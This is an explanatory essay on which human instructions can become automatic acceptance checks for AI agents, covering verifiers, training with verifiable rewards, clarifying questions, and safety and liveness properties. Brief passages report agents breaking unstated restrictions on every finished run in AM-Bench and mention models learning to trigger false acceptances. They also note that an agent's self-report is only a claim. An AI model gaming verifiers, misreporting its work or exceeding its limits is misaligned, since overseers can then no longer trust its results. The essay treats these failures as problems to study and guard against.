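# Which human instructions can be turned into automatic acceptance checks

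## What it means to check an instruction automatically

An automatic acceptance check is a procedure that examines finished work and passes or fails it without a person having to look. Programmers have relied on such checks for decades, mostly as tests that run whenever someone changes a program. The idea has spread because people now give goals in ordinary language to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that work through a task in many steps, using files, databases, email and other tools. An agent may process ten thousand records in an afternoon, too many for a person to read, so some of the checking has to be automatic. How much can be automated depends on what the person wanted and how precisely anyone can state it.

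Suppose the manager of a small company types this to an agent that has access to the company's database and mail:

> Merge the duplicate customer records, keep each customer's latest address, back up first, send the sales team a short, tactful email about the changes, and don't break anything.

### From the manager's words to a verdict

Those 28 words are the instruction. The manager's intent is everything she wants from the result, including what she did not say. She surely wants each customer's order history to survive the merge, and she does not want the email to reach the customers themselves, but she stated neither. A requirement is one condition that the result, or the way the agent reached it, must meet. "Back up first" is a requirement on how the agent reaches the result, because a backup made after the merge would contain the wrong data.

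Most requirements are too loose to test as they stand. An acceptance criterion states a requirement precisely enough to answer yes or no for a given result, and a verifier is a procedure that takes the result and returns pass or fail without a person. A verifier can err in two directions. In a false acceptance it passes a result that does not meet the requirement; in a false rejection it fails a result that does. Here is how the terms apply to the address:

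| Term | Applied to "keep each customer's latest address" |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Each merged record holds the customer's current address. |
| Acceptance criterion | The address in the merged record is the one with the newest "last updated" date among the duplicates. |
| Verifier | A script finds that newest entry in the backup and compares the two addresses character by character. |
| False acceptance | A clerk fixed a typo in an old address yesterday, so the script passes a record with the old address. |
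| False rejection | The agent wrote "Mill Street" where the backup has "Mill St.", so the script fails a correct record. |

The two errors have different origins. A person would not be confused by "Mill St.", and a better comparison would fix the script's mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives a similar example from mathematics, in which a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The clerk's typo is a worse problem. The script correctly applied the criterion someone chose, but "most recently updated" does not mean quite the same thing as "current", and nothing in the script shows that the criterion was a poor choice.

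A verifier must at least distinguish a completed task from one that hasn't been started. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *UI-Mate* (2026) formally requires the verifier to fail the task's starting state and pass a reference state in which the task is complete. A verifier can meet this condition and still accept wrong results. If the task is to delete particular customer records, for example, a script that only checks whether the number of records has fallen would also pass an agent that deleted records at random. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage, which tests whether the verifier matches the instruction and not just the reference.

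Splitting the instruction up also makes failures easier to locate. With one verdict on the whole sentence, the manager wouldn't know whether the backup or the email had gone wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a method for training language models, splits prompts in the same way. A model turns each prompt into a fixed list of essential yes/no criteria, and a model then judges each one separately.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

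Automatic checking pays because, for many tasks, confirming a result costs far less than producing it. Mathematics supplied an extreme case in July 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move every point of a space to another point by formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space around any point, and the conjecture held that some other polynomial map must then reverse it. The two-dimensional version dates from 1884 and the general one from 1939, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. On 19 July 2026, in the dating of Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Levent Alpöge refuted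 it in three dimensions. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had used its model Claude Fable 5. The whole counterexample fits on a few lines:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A checker has to confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends different points to the same place, so that no map can reverse it. A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao lists three such points: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone who remembers school algebra can test. At the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

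Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a general map of this degree, the determinant has more than 1,300 coefficients that must all vanish, while each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that he received the example by email within hours and could not tell how Alpöge had arrived at it. Nobody needed to know this to accept the example. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated 20 July, already contained a proof in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

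Monash Lens reports that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed to have proved the same conjecture, and that each proof contained a subtle error. A proof in ordinary prose is harder to check than a counterexample, because it is a long argument that can fail at any step, while a counterexample is one object with two properties to test. How hard a result is to check therefore depends on its form as well as on the problem.

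### When checking costs as much as doing

Some tasks are about as hard to check as to do. In his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as computing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives a more practical example, in which the task is to pull one figure from a particular table in each of a million PDF files, some of which store the tables as images. To check any answer, a person must repeat the task by opening the file, finding the table and reading off the figure.

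Part of the manager's instruction requires deciding whether records such as "J. Smith, 12 Mill Street" and "Jane Smith, 4 Station Road" belong to one customer or two. Whoever checks the agent's decision needs the same evidence the agent needed, and weak evidence makes both judgments uncertain. Yang argues that using a second language model as the checker is circular in such cases, because it is unclear how much credibility the second model adds.

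In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models helped more as checkers in mathematics, logic and Sudoku than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Models were also prone to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, and a checker from a different model family brought larger gains than a model that checked itself. A second opinion on a factual question can therefore still be useful if it comes from a different source.

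The gap in effort between doing a task and checking it can also vary within one kind of work. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often AI search agents called their search tool. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web, the model GLM-4.5 needed an average of 75.3 calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. On the easier questions of a test called GAIA, the model K2 needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check one. These counts don't show whether the checks were correct, but they suggest that the gap is largest where the search is hardest.

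Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to check with an answer key, and a program becomes quick to check once someone has written enough tests. The manager could likewise mark a hundred pairs of records as "same customer" or "different customers" before the agent starts, and a script could then score the agent on those pairs instantly. She still has to use her judgement, but she does so earlier and only on a sample. How well the score reflects the agent's work on the other records depends on how well the sample represents them.

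### Why checks matter for training

Developers can also use a verifier to train the agent that does the work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer gives a language model a problem, runs a verifier on its attempts, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It replaced a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score results, with a simple function that gave 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. Half of its roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with constraints that a function could test. This stage raised the smaller model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.3 to 87.6. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, was calling the method "the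 de facto new major stage" of training. Developers now sort tasks by whether a verifier can check them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an openly available model, describes one training method for tasks with a verifier and another, which uses a learned scorer, for the rest. A false acceptance lets through one bad result when a company uses a verifier only to accept work, but in training it teaches the model to produce more of them.

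Wei's essay turns this dependence into a general claim, the verifier's law, which also circulates as the verifier's rule. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks "verifiable" into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes no more than a few seconds.
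3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely, which Wei calls low noise.
5. The scores are graded, so that a trainer can rank solutions and need not just divide them into good and bad.

The address criterion does well on these conditions. A script can compare thousands of records in seconds, and the share of correct addresses serves as a graded score. The tactful email fails the first condition, since two sales managers may disagree about whether the same message is tactful. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states as a proposition that such disagreement prevents any verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same result from being perfectly accurate. Karpathy's shorter list, also quoted by Willison (2025), includes a condition that Wei leaves out. The task must be resettable, so that the model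 can start again. An agent can practise merging any number of times on a copy of the database, but hardly at all on the live one.

Wei supports the rule mainly by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei concedes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could have counted against the rule. The essay also measures neither quantity, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. The low-noise condition is looser than it sounds. In the coding experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the model scored within a percentage point of its result under a clean verifier even when the verifier made one kind of random error at a rate of 20%. Gupta and Joshi read the literature as showing that the kind of error matters more than the rate, because random errors mostly slow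 learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) applied a similar list of conditions to jobs across the American economy. They had a language model rate 17,951 job tasks on eight properties that make reinforcement learning feasible, such as how one would verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. Data entry keyers scored highest of 894 occupations, at 76 out of 100, but verification was one of the two lowest-scoring properties overall. Ratings also depended on the job, since drafting correspondence is routine for a legal secretary but high-stakes for a chief executive. The ratings are forecasts of what training could achieve, and nobody has yet compared them with actual training results.

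### Three research traditions

The tools for turning requirements into checks come from three bodies of work that developed largely separately. Formal specification means stating required behaviour in a language that a machine can check, as Ramos and colleagues did for the counterexample. In software testing, research on test oracles examines how a tester can know whether a program's output is right, including when there is no correct output to compare it with. Reward modelling trains a model on people's preferences so that it can score work for which nobody can write an exact rule.

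*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies proof checkers, unit tests and reward models as verifiers. It also includes a hybrid that runs tests first and then has a learned judge evaluate qualities such as style or safety. The manager's instruction probably needs such a hybrid, with a script to check the addresses and some kind of judge to evaluate the email. It is harder to say which of the two should check "Don't break anything", because she has not said what "anything" includes.

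## Finding out what the instruction leaves unsaid

An instruction that looks precise can leave as much open as a vague one like "Don't break anything." *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap.

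A tester who has only the instruction's wording might check that no number appears twice in the output and that every number from the input appears in it. This check is exact and fast, but if the user wanted [1, 3, 4], it fails every correct program and passes wrong ones. A looser check, which requires only that no number appears twice, accepts both answers but would also accept an empty list. Running either check more often would not expose the fault, because the tester still wouldn't know what the user wants. Having one language model write both the program and the check doesn't help much either, since it may well use the same wrong interpretation for both.

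### Asking with an example

The way out is to ask the user, and a well-chosen example makes the question easy to answer:

1. List the plausible readings of the instruction.
2. Find an input on which they give different results. The list [1, 3, 4] is useless here because both readings leave it unchanged, while [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] separates them.
3. Ask the person what the result should be for that input.
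4. Keep the answer as a test, which every later version of the program must pass.

One question may not be enough to find out what a user wants. A user who wants one copy of each number in [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might want to keep the first copy, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or the last, which gives [1, 3, 2, 4]. Someone else might expect ascending order, which gives the same result as keeping the first copy. Another input, such as [3, 1, 3], would distinguish these two rules, because keeping the first copy gives [3, 1] and sorting gives [1, 3]. Each test also specifies the output for only one input. Covering all inputs takes a general rule such as a postcondition, which is a condition that every output must satisfy.

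*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that automates the procedure. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs, which stand in for the possible readings of the instruction, and a batch of possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then scores each test by dividing the smaller of its pass and fail counts by the larger. It asks the user about the test with the highest score. If 50 of 100 candidates pass a test and 50 fail, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If 90 pass, the score is 1/9. If all of them pass, the score is 0, and asking about the test would probably eliminate nothing.

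The user replies that the test is right, wrong or meaningless for this program. TiCoder discards the candidate programs that contradict a "right" or "wrong" reply, then presents another test. In Lahiri's example, the user requests a program that finds the elements two lists share, and TiCoder presents a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. A reply of "wrong" means that each shared element should appear only once.

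Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Lahiri, one of the researchers, describes them as professional developers, but the paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to pick the one correct program from five candidates. They succeeded 40% of the time when they simply saw all five programs, and 84% of the time when they first answered yes-or-no questions about two tests. With the questions, they also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

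A third assistant asked participants to supply the expected output themselves. They succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who was shown that answer accepted it. Half of those who had to work it out themselves wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards the correct program along with the wrong ones. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

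The study is small, and its participants worked from task descriptions that the researchers had written, so it tested how well people apply a clear description rather than how well they know what they want. Lahiri also concedes that results so far concern self-contained functions, without the side effects and dependencies of real software. If all of TiCoder's candidate programs share a misreading, no test separates them, and the user may never see the question that would reveal it.

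Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on hundreds of problems, using a correct reference program to answer its questions in place of a user. On a set of beginner-level Python problems, GPT-4's first-choice program was correct 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one and 84% after five. Real users would gain less, since the reference program never answers wrongly.

People seem to find general rules harder to judge than single examples. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions, each with a rule that a language model had written about its output. The programmers recognised correct rules 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about chance level, and were equally confident in both. One incorrect rule was for a function that checks whether any two numbers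 in a list are close together. The rule skipped pairs of equal numbers, when it should only have avoided comparing an entry with itself. Plain English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident. No experiment has compared rules and examples directly, but a user who approves a rule should probably also see a few cases that it accepts and rejects.

### What counts as a duplicate customer

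The manager's "duplicate customer records" contains the same kind of gap. Two plausible rules are that records belong to one customer if they share an email address, or if they share a name and a postal address. An agent can run both rules over the whole database without changing anything and list the pairs on which they disagree. It then shows the manager a few of those pairs:

| Pair of records | Same email | Same name and postal address | Manager's answer |
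|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Smith, 12 Mill Street, and Jane Smith, 4 Station Road, with one email address | merge | keep apart | One customer, who moved |
| Ann Lee and Tom Lee, both 9 Hill Road, with one email address | merge | keep apart | Two customers |
| David Brown, 7 Park Lane, twice, with two email addresses | keep apart | merge | Two customers, father and son |

Her answers eliminate both rules. The first would merge the Lees, and the second would merge the Browns and leave Jane Smith with two records. A third rule, which requires the same name and the same email address, matches her answers on all three pairs. The agent can now look for pairs that this rule and another candidate would treat differently, and it can test whatever rule it finally uses against her three answers.

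Choosing pairs this way gets more information from each answer than a random sample would, because most random pairs are so clearly different that any sensible rule gets them right. But it misses errors that all the rules share. A woman who married, changed her name and registered again with a new email address is two customers under every rule so far, so she never appears on the list of disagreements. A sample chosen differently, for instance from customers who share a phone number, could catch her. The manager may also not know whether the two David Browns are the same man. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a question, since a guess would become a test like any other answer.

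### Inferring, asking and stating assumptions

Instructions leave out more details than anyone is willing to answer questions about. Besides asking, an agent can infer a missing detail from context, or state what it assumed and let the person correct it.

A model can often infer unstated requirements correctly, without any work from the person. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They gave models prompts that stated half of a task's requirements and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions, such as including a weather warning.

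These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well guess better. But a newer version may also miss requirements that the previous one guessed correctly. When developers moved to a newer version, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o, for example, made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Developers couldn't simply state every requirement, either. Models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when a prompt contained 19 of them.

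Guessing fails most quietly when the missing information is a restriction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave agents 48 computer tasks in several versions, each with a different part of the instruction missing or ambiguous. They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and operates its tools. The evaluators held agents to the full instruction throughout, including what they had not been told:

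| What the agent was told | Completed the task | Completed it within the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Everything except the goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Everything except the restrictions | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When an instruction leaves out the goal, the work is left unfinished, which anyone would notice. When the restrictions were left out, agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke a rule. A verifier that checked only for task completion would have passed them all. This result overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents access to forbidden tools. But the manager faces a similar problem. She never said that the email must not go to customers, so a script that checks only whether the sales team received it would pass even if customers received it too.

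An agent can recover much of the missing detail by asking, if it realises it should. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from complete instructions and let agents question a simulated user, a language model that was given the deleted details and answered only questions about them. On 100 tool-using tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved at least once in three tries, its score fell to 47 without the details and recovered to 78 when it could ask. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its score rose from 69 to 91. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs on those tasks, and its score did not improve.

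How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting to help, and in others that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and it recovered less of the lost performance when it asked fewer.

Agents ask least about missing restrictions, where asking matters most. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering their agents' questions, without actually answering them, by substituting results from the complete instruction wherever an agent had asked. Answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only to 3.2% when restrictions were missing, because agents rarely asked about them. A missing goal leaves an agent stuck, but it can keep working without a restriction, so nothing prompts it to ask.

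Vague words, such as "duplicate", may also be harder to notice than missing ones. In Pu and colleagues' trials, a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a wrong assumption with confidence, whereas deleting the detail could prompt them to ask a question.

Developers now directly test and train agents' ability to ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026) scores coding agents on whether their questions cover the key gaps in an ambiguous request, and a simulated user gives scripted answers. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, trains the agent with simulated users who reveal missing facts only when asked. The reward depends on the final state of the computer, so a question raises the reward only if the answer leads to a correct result.

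The third option is stating assumptions, where the agent works first and then shows the person which choices it made. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) presents a tool that does this for code. A model lists every decision in a program that the request did not require, with an alternative for each. The developer confirms or changes each decision, and the tool rewrites only the affected lines. A seven-line program that finds two numbers with a given sum contained four such decisions, including whether to return the numbers or their positions and what to return if no such pair exists. Wu counted an average of 3.8 such decisions per task across 180 small programming tasks.

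Finding these decisions reliably is difficult. Wu scored the tool from 0 to 1, combining the share of real assumptions it found with the share of its findings that were real. The best combination of openly available models reached 0.82 for naming the right kind of decision, but 0.66 for naming the decision itself. GPT-4o drafted the reference list, and people verified only 109 of its 676 entries, so these scores partly measure agreement between models. When the tool revised a decision, 83.3% of the resulting programs compiled, compared with all of them when a model rewrote the whole function. Wu did not measure how often developers notice a wrong assumption on the tool's list, and the results of Kaufman and colleagues give some reason to worry that they would miss some.

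For the manager, the choice depends mainly on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The agent can infer the format of its report, since she can easily have it changed. It can state its assumptions about merging, as long as she sees them before the merge runs. It should ask who may receive the email, because nobody can unsend it, though it would be better if she specified this in the original instruction. Huang and colleagues likewise advise users to start by stating which actions and data access are permitted.

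### What questions cannot recover

All these methods assume that the user already knows the answer and only has to be asked. In the benchmarks, simulated users have the missing details from the start. Even in UserBench, a test that Pu and colleagues describe, where users reveal their preferences bit by bit, those preferences already exist. But people often form their preferences when they see a result. The manager may realise only when she reads a polite draft that it seems to blame the sales team for the duplicates, and no question could have drawn that answer from her beforehand.

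Showing the manager an early result helps her notice what she left unsaid. In the TiCoder study, participants without suggested tests struggled to say what confused them about a task until they had thought of an example. One was unsure what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant and managed to ask only by trying the numbers 1, 2, 4, 1. Before doing anything final, the agent could merge twenty records on a copy of the database, draft the email, and show her both. Anything she objects to becomes a new requirement, and she may also want to revise some of her earlier answers.

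Yang and colleagues point out that a task has no fixed set of requirements because developers have different priorities. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important, and some of the resulting requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim conflicted with other rules about its format.

Suppose the sales team wants a merged database to have one record per person, while the accounts department wants one per billing address because its invoices depend on that. Both can answer every question clearly and consistently, but no single database can pass the tests that come from both sets of answers. More questions would show which records they disagree about, but someone with authority over both departments would still have to decide whose tests to keep.

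## Sorting requirements by what a checker can observe

Nobody can check a requirement, even one that everyone agrees on, if no record shows whether the agent met it. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, describe this problem in the standing instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. "Run the linter" is clear and concrete (a linter is a program that scans code for likely mistakes), but the files the agent produces don't show whether it ran one. Voria et al. therefore assess an instruction's observability separately from whether it is explicit and whether an agent can act on it.

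Some evidence costs much more to collect than other evidence. These questions sort a requirement by the cheapest evidence that would settle it:

1. Does any record that the checker can read contain the evidence? If not, someone has to set up such a record before the agent starts, or do without an automatic check.
2. Does the final state settle the matter, if necessary alongside a copy of the starting state?
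3. If not, does one event settle it, such as a single email or command?
4. If not, does the order of several events settle it?
5. If not, does it take a comparison of several runs?
6. Whatever the evidence, is there an agreed standard for passing, or only someone's judgement?

The search for evidence stops at the first kind that is enough, but the question about standards applies to every requirement. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a tool for enforcing rules on agents through the operating system, sorts written rules into similar tiers but sets matters of judgement aside first. Leaving them until last makes more sense, because whoever judges them also needs evidence.

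*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting checks on a coding agent. One example is the rule that the reason for a workaround in the code must remain understandable after an edit. A model or a person has to judge this, and needs to see both the edited file and the explanation that was there before the edit. Without the old text, even an excellent judge can't tell what the agent removed.

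### Whether a record exists

Whether a checker can tell that a requirement was met depends on what someone chose to record. If the harness logs every command the agent runs, "run the linter" becomes easy to check. It also matters who writes the record. An agent's message that it has made a backup is only a claim, so the checker can look instead for an entry in the database server's log, which is evidence as long as the agent has no permission to edit that log.

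The evidence from a run can also show that a requirement never applied. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, uses rules narrow enough for this evidence to show a pass, a fail or "not applicable". Suppose the manager adds, "If two records have different phone numbers, keep both." The rule doesn't apply to a pair with the same number, and counting such pairs as passes would make the agent look more careful than it was. If the log is missing, the rule may have applied and the agent may have broken it, so a verifier that can only pass or fail should fail the result, or someone should review it.

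### States, events and their order

The checker can verify the address requirement from the final state by comparing the merged records with the backup once the agent has finished. The final state doesn't show who received the email, so the checker also needs the mail server's log. A single message to a customer in that log proves a failure, but the log can prove success only if it contains every email the agent sent.

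"Back up first" requires the backup to happen before the merge. The result is a backup file and a merged database whichever came first, and neither event is wrong in itself. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar rule from computer security, that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. To check either rule, a checker has to keep track of what has already happened.

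Rules about order can easily forbid too much. The agent has to read the customer table before writing to the sales team about the changes, so this security rule would make the manager's task impossible. She presumably cares whether customers' data leaves the company. To check that, a program would have to follow the data from one event to the next, which is harder than comparing times.

The timing of a check also matters. While merging two records, the agent may delete the old one before moving its orders to the new one, briefly leaving some orders without an owner. A checker that required every order to have an owner throughout would reject a correct merge, while one that ran only at the end would accept it. In *TellOnce*, checks on edited files run after the agent has written the file, so a failed check can only lead to a revision. That is good enough for a file, but a sent email can't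 be revised, so a checker should examine the list of recipients before the agent sends it.

### When a record can prove failure

Some requirements allow a checker to report a failure while the agent is still working, and others don't. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that ends simply repeats its last state for ever. A property P is a set of runs, namely those that meet the requirement. Two kinds of property matter most:

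- A **safety property** says that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, for every run σ outside P there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation at all, still make a run outside P.
- A **liveness property** says that something good eventually happens. However badly a run has begun, it can still go on to satisfy the property. Formally, for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

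"Never email a customer" is a safety property, and the first such email violates it. "Reply to every customer" is a liveness property, of the kind Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service. Suppose an agent runs a company's mailbox continuously and one customer has waited three weeks for a reply. The agent has not yet violated the instruction, because it may still reply later. For the same reason, a checker could watch the log for years and never have grounds to report a violation.

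Adding a deadline makes it possible for a log to prove a failure. If the instruction is to reply within two days, a log that covers two days without a reply proves a failure, and a reply on the third day doesn't undo it. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) describes eventual response as a classical liveness property, while response within a set time has many characteristics of safety. The paper explains this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. This condition matters in practice because an agent's log that breaks off after thirty hours will never show a missed deadline on its own, so the checker needs a separate clock.

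The end of a task acts as a deadline. Once the agent reports that it is finished and loses access to the mail system, it can no longer send the sales team their email. If the email isn't in the log by then, the checker can fail the run. Agents that work indefinitely never reach this point, so their instructions need explicit deadlines.

Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Back up first" requires that the agent change no customer record before the backup is complete, which is a safety property, and that it eventually make a backup, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They took the smallest safety property that contains P, which may allow some runs that P excludes, and then constructed a liveness property that excludes exactly those runs.

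The manager needs a checker that tests both the prohibitions and the existence of a backup. An agent that does nothing violates no prohibitions, so a checker that tested only those would pass the task's starting state, which *UI-Mate* requires a verifier to fail. A checker that tested only whether a backup exists would pass an agent that made one after the merge.

### Comparing several runs

Some requirements can't be checked from one run, even with a complete log. Suppose a bank uses an agent to screen loan applications and tells it that nationality must not affect the decision. The agent declines a Brazilian applicant with a low income. Even if the decision is reasonable and the log never mentions nationality, the bank can't confirm that the agent complied without knowing what it would have decided if the applicant had been Portuguese, which the log doesn't show.

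The bank can test whether nationality affects the agent's decisions by submitting the same application twice, with only the nationality changed. If the agent approves one and declines the other, the pair proves that nationality made a difference, though either decision might have been acceptable alone. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A requirement is k-safety if every violation can be proved with at most k runs, finished or unfinished, so the nationality rule is 2-safety. They proved that checking a k-safety requirement on one system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies running side by side. For the bank, that property is violated when two copies reach different decisions on applications that differ only in nationality.

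This test assumes that the agent always makes the same decision on the same application, but agents built on language models often don't. Suppose an agent approves a borderline application 70% of the time, whatever the nationality. Two runs will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so one mismatched pair doesn't show that nationality affected the decision. The bank has to compare approval rates instead, and with the usual statistical thresholds it would need roughly 350 runs per nationality to detect a drop from 70% to 60%. It also has to decide what else to change in the application, since an applicant's name, address or previous employers may also reveal nationality.

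Requirements on averages are hard to check for a different reason. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a requirement that a system's mean response time over all its runs stay below one second. No finite set of slow runs can show that a system violates this requirement, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down. A maximum for each response is much easier to check, since one slow response violates it, but it is also stricter. A company that cares about the average can instead set a period, for example by requiring a mean below one second in March, so that the checker has a complete set of responses to average.

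Approval of a system's behaviour as a whole may also stop being valid when someone restricts the system. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program meets the requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret. If a developer removes the first two options, the program can still do only things it could do before, but it now reveals the secret every time. Removing runs never makes a system violate a safety requirement it already met, even one that compares runs. However, it can make approval rates fail a comparison they previously passed, so the bank should repeat its comparison after every change to the agent, including one that only removes options.

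### What no general checker can decide

A requirement may also cover runs that haven't happened yet. If the manager asks for a script that merges duplicates every night, she wants it to work on every future version of the database. A theorem from Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, seems to rule out checking this. It concerns the sets of numbers that programs generate. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether its set has the property. The same holds for other properties of what programs compute, as opposed to properties of their text, such as its length.

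The manager's script shows why. Suppose a checker could take any program and decide whether it always merges duplicates correctly. For any program A, we could write a program T that runs A, ignores its output, and then merges duplicates correctly. T is a correct merging program if A eventually stops, but it never starts merging if A runs forever, so checking T would reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

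Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI models in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a judge function, which takes a model's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. No program can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. They stress that this result is about arbitrary models, and that developers can still build models from parts and operations they have proved to preserve the desired property.

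Rice also conceded in the original paper that special methods will exist for particular functions. The manager has only one script to check, perhaps forty lines long, so she doesn't need a checker that works for all programs. A programmer can test the script on many databases or prove that it follows the merging rule. If the script is too convoluted to prove correct, she can ask for a simpler one.

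Most acceptance checks don't raise the problem, because they examine a result rather than a program. For example, comparing a finished database with its backup means going through two finite tables, which always finishes.

A more common obstacle is the amount of computation a check requires. Melo and colleagues note that if a model always halts and takes inputs of L bits, someone could in principle test it on all 2^L possible inputs. But for inputs of just 300 bits, less than a line of text, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities.

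Melo and colleagues suggest avoiding the search by running the judge function on each output. If an output fails, the system returns a substitute known to be acceptable. The manager could do the same with her nightly script by checking every merge and restoring the backup whenever one fails. She would never have to prove anything about the script, though on some nights she would get no merge. The guarantee of an acceptable output is only as good as the judge function, and Melo and colleagues concede that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

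### Agreed standards and personal judgement

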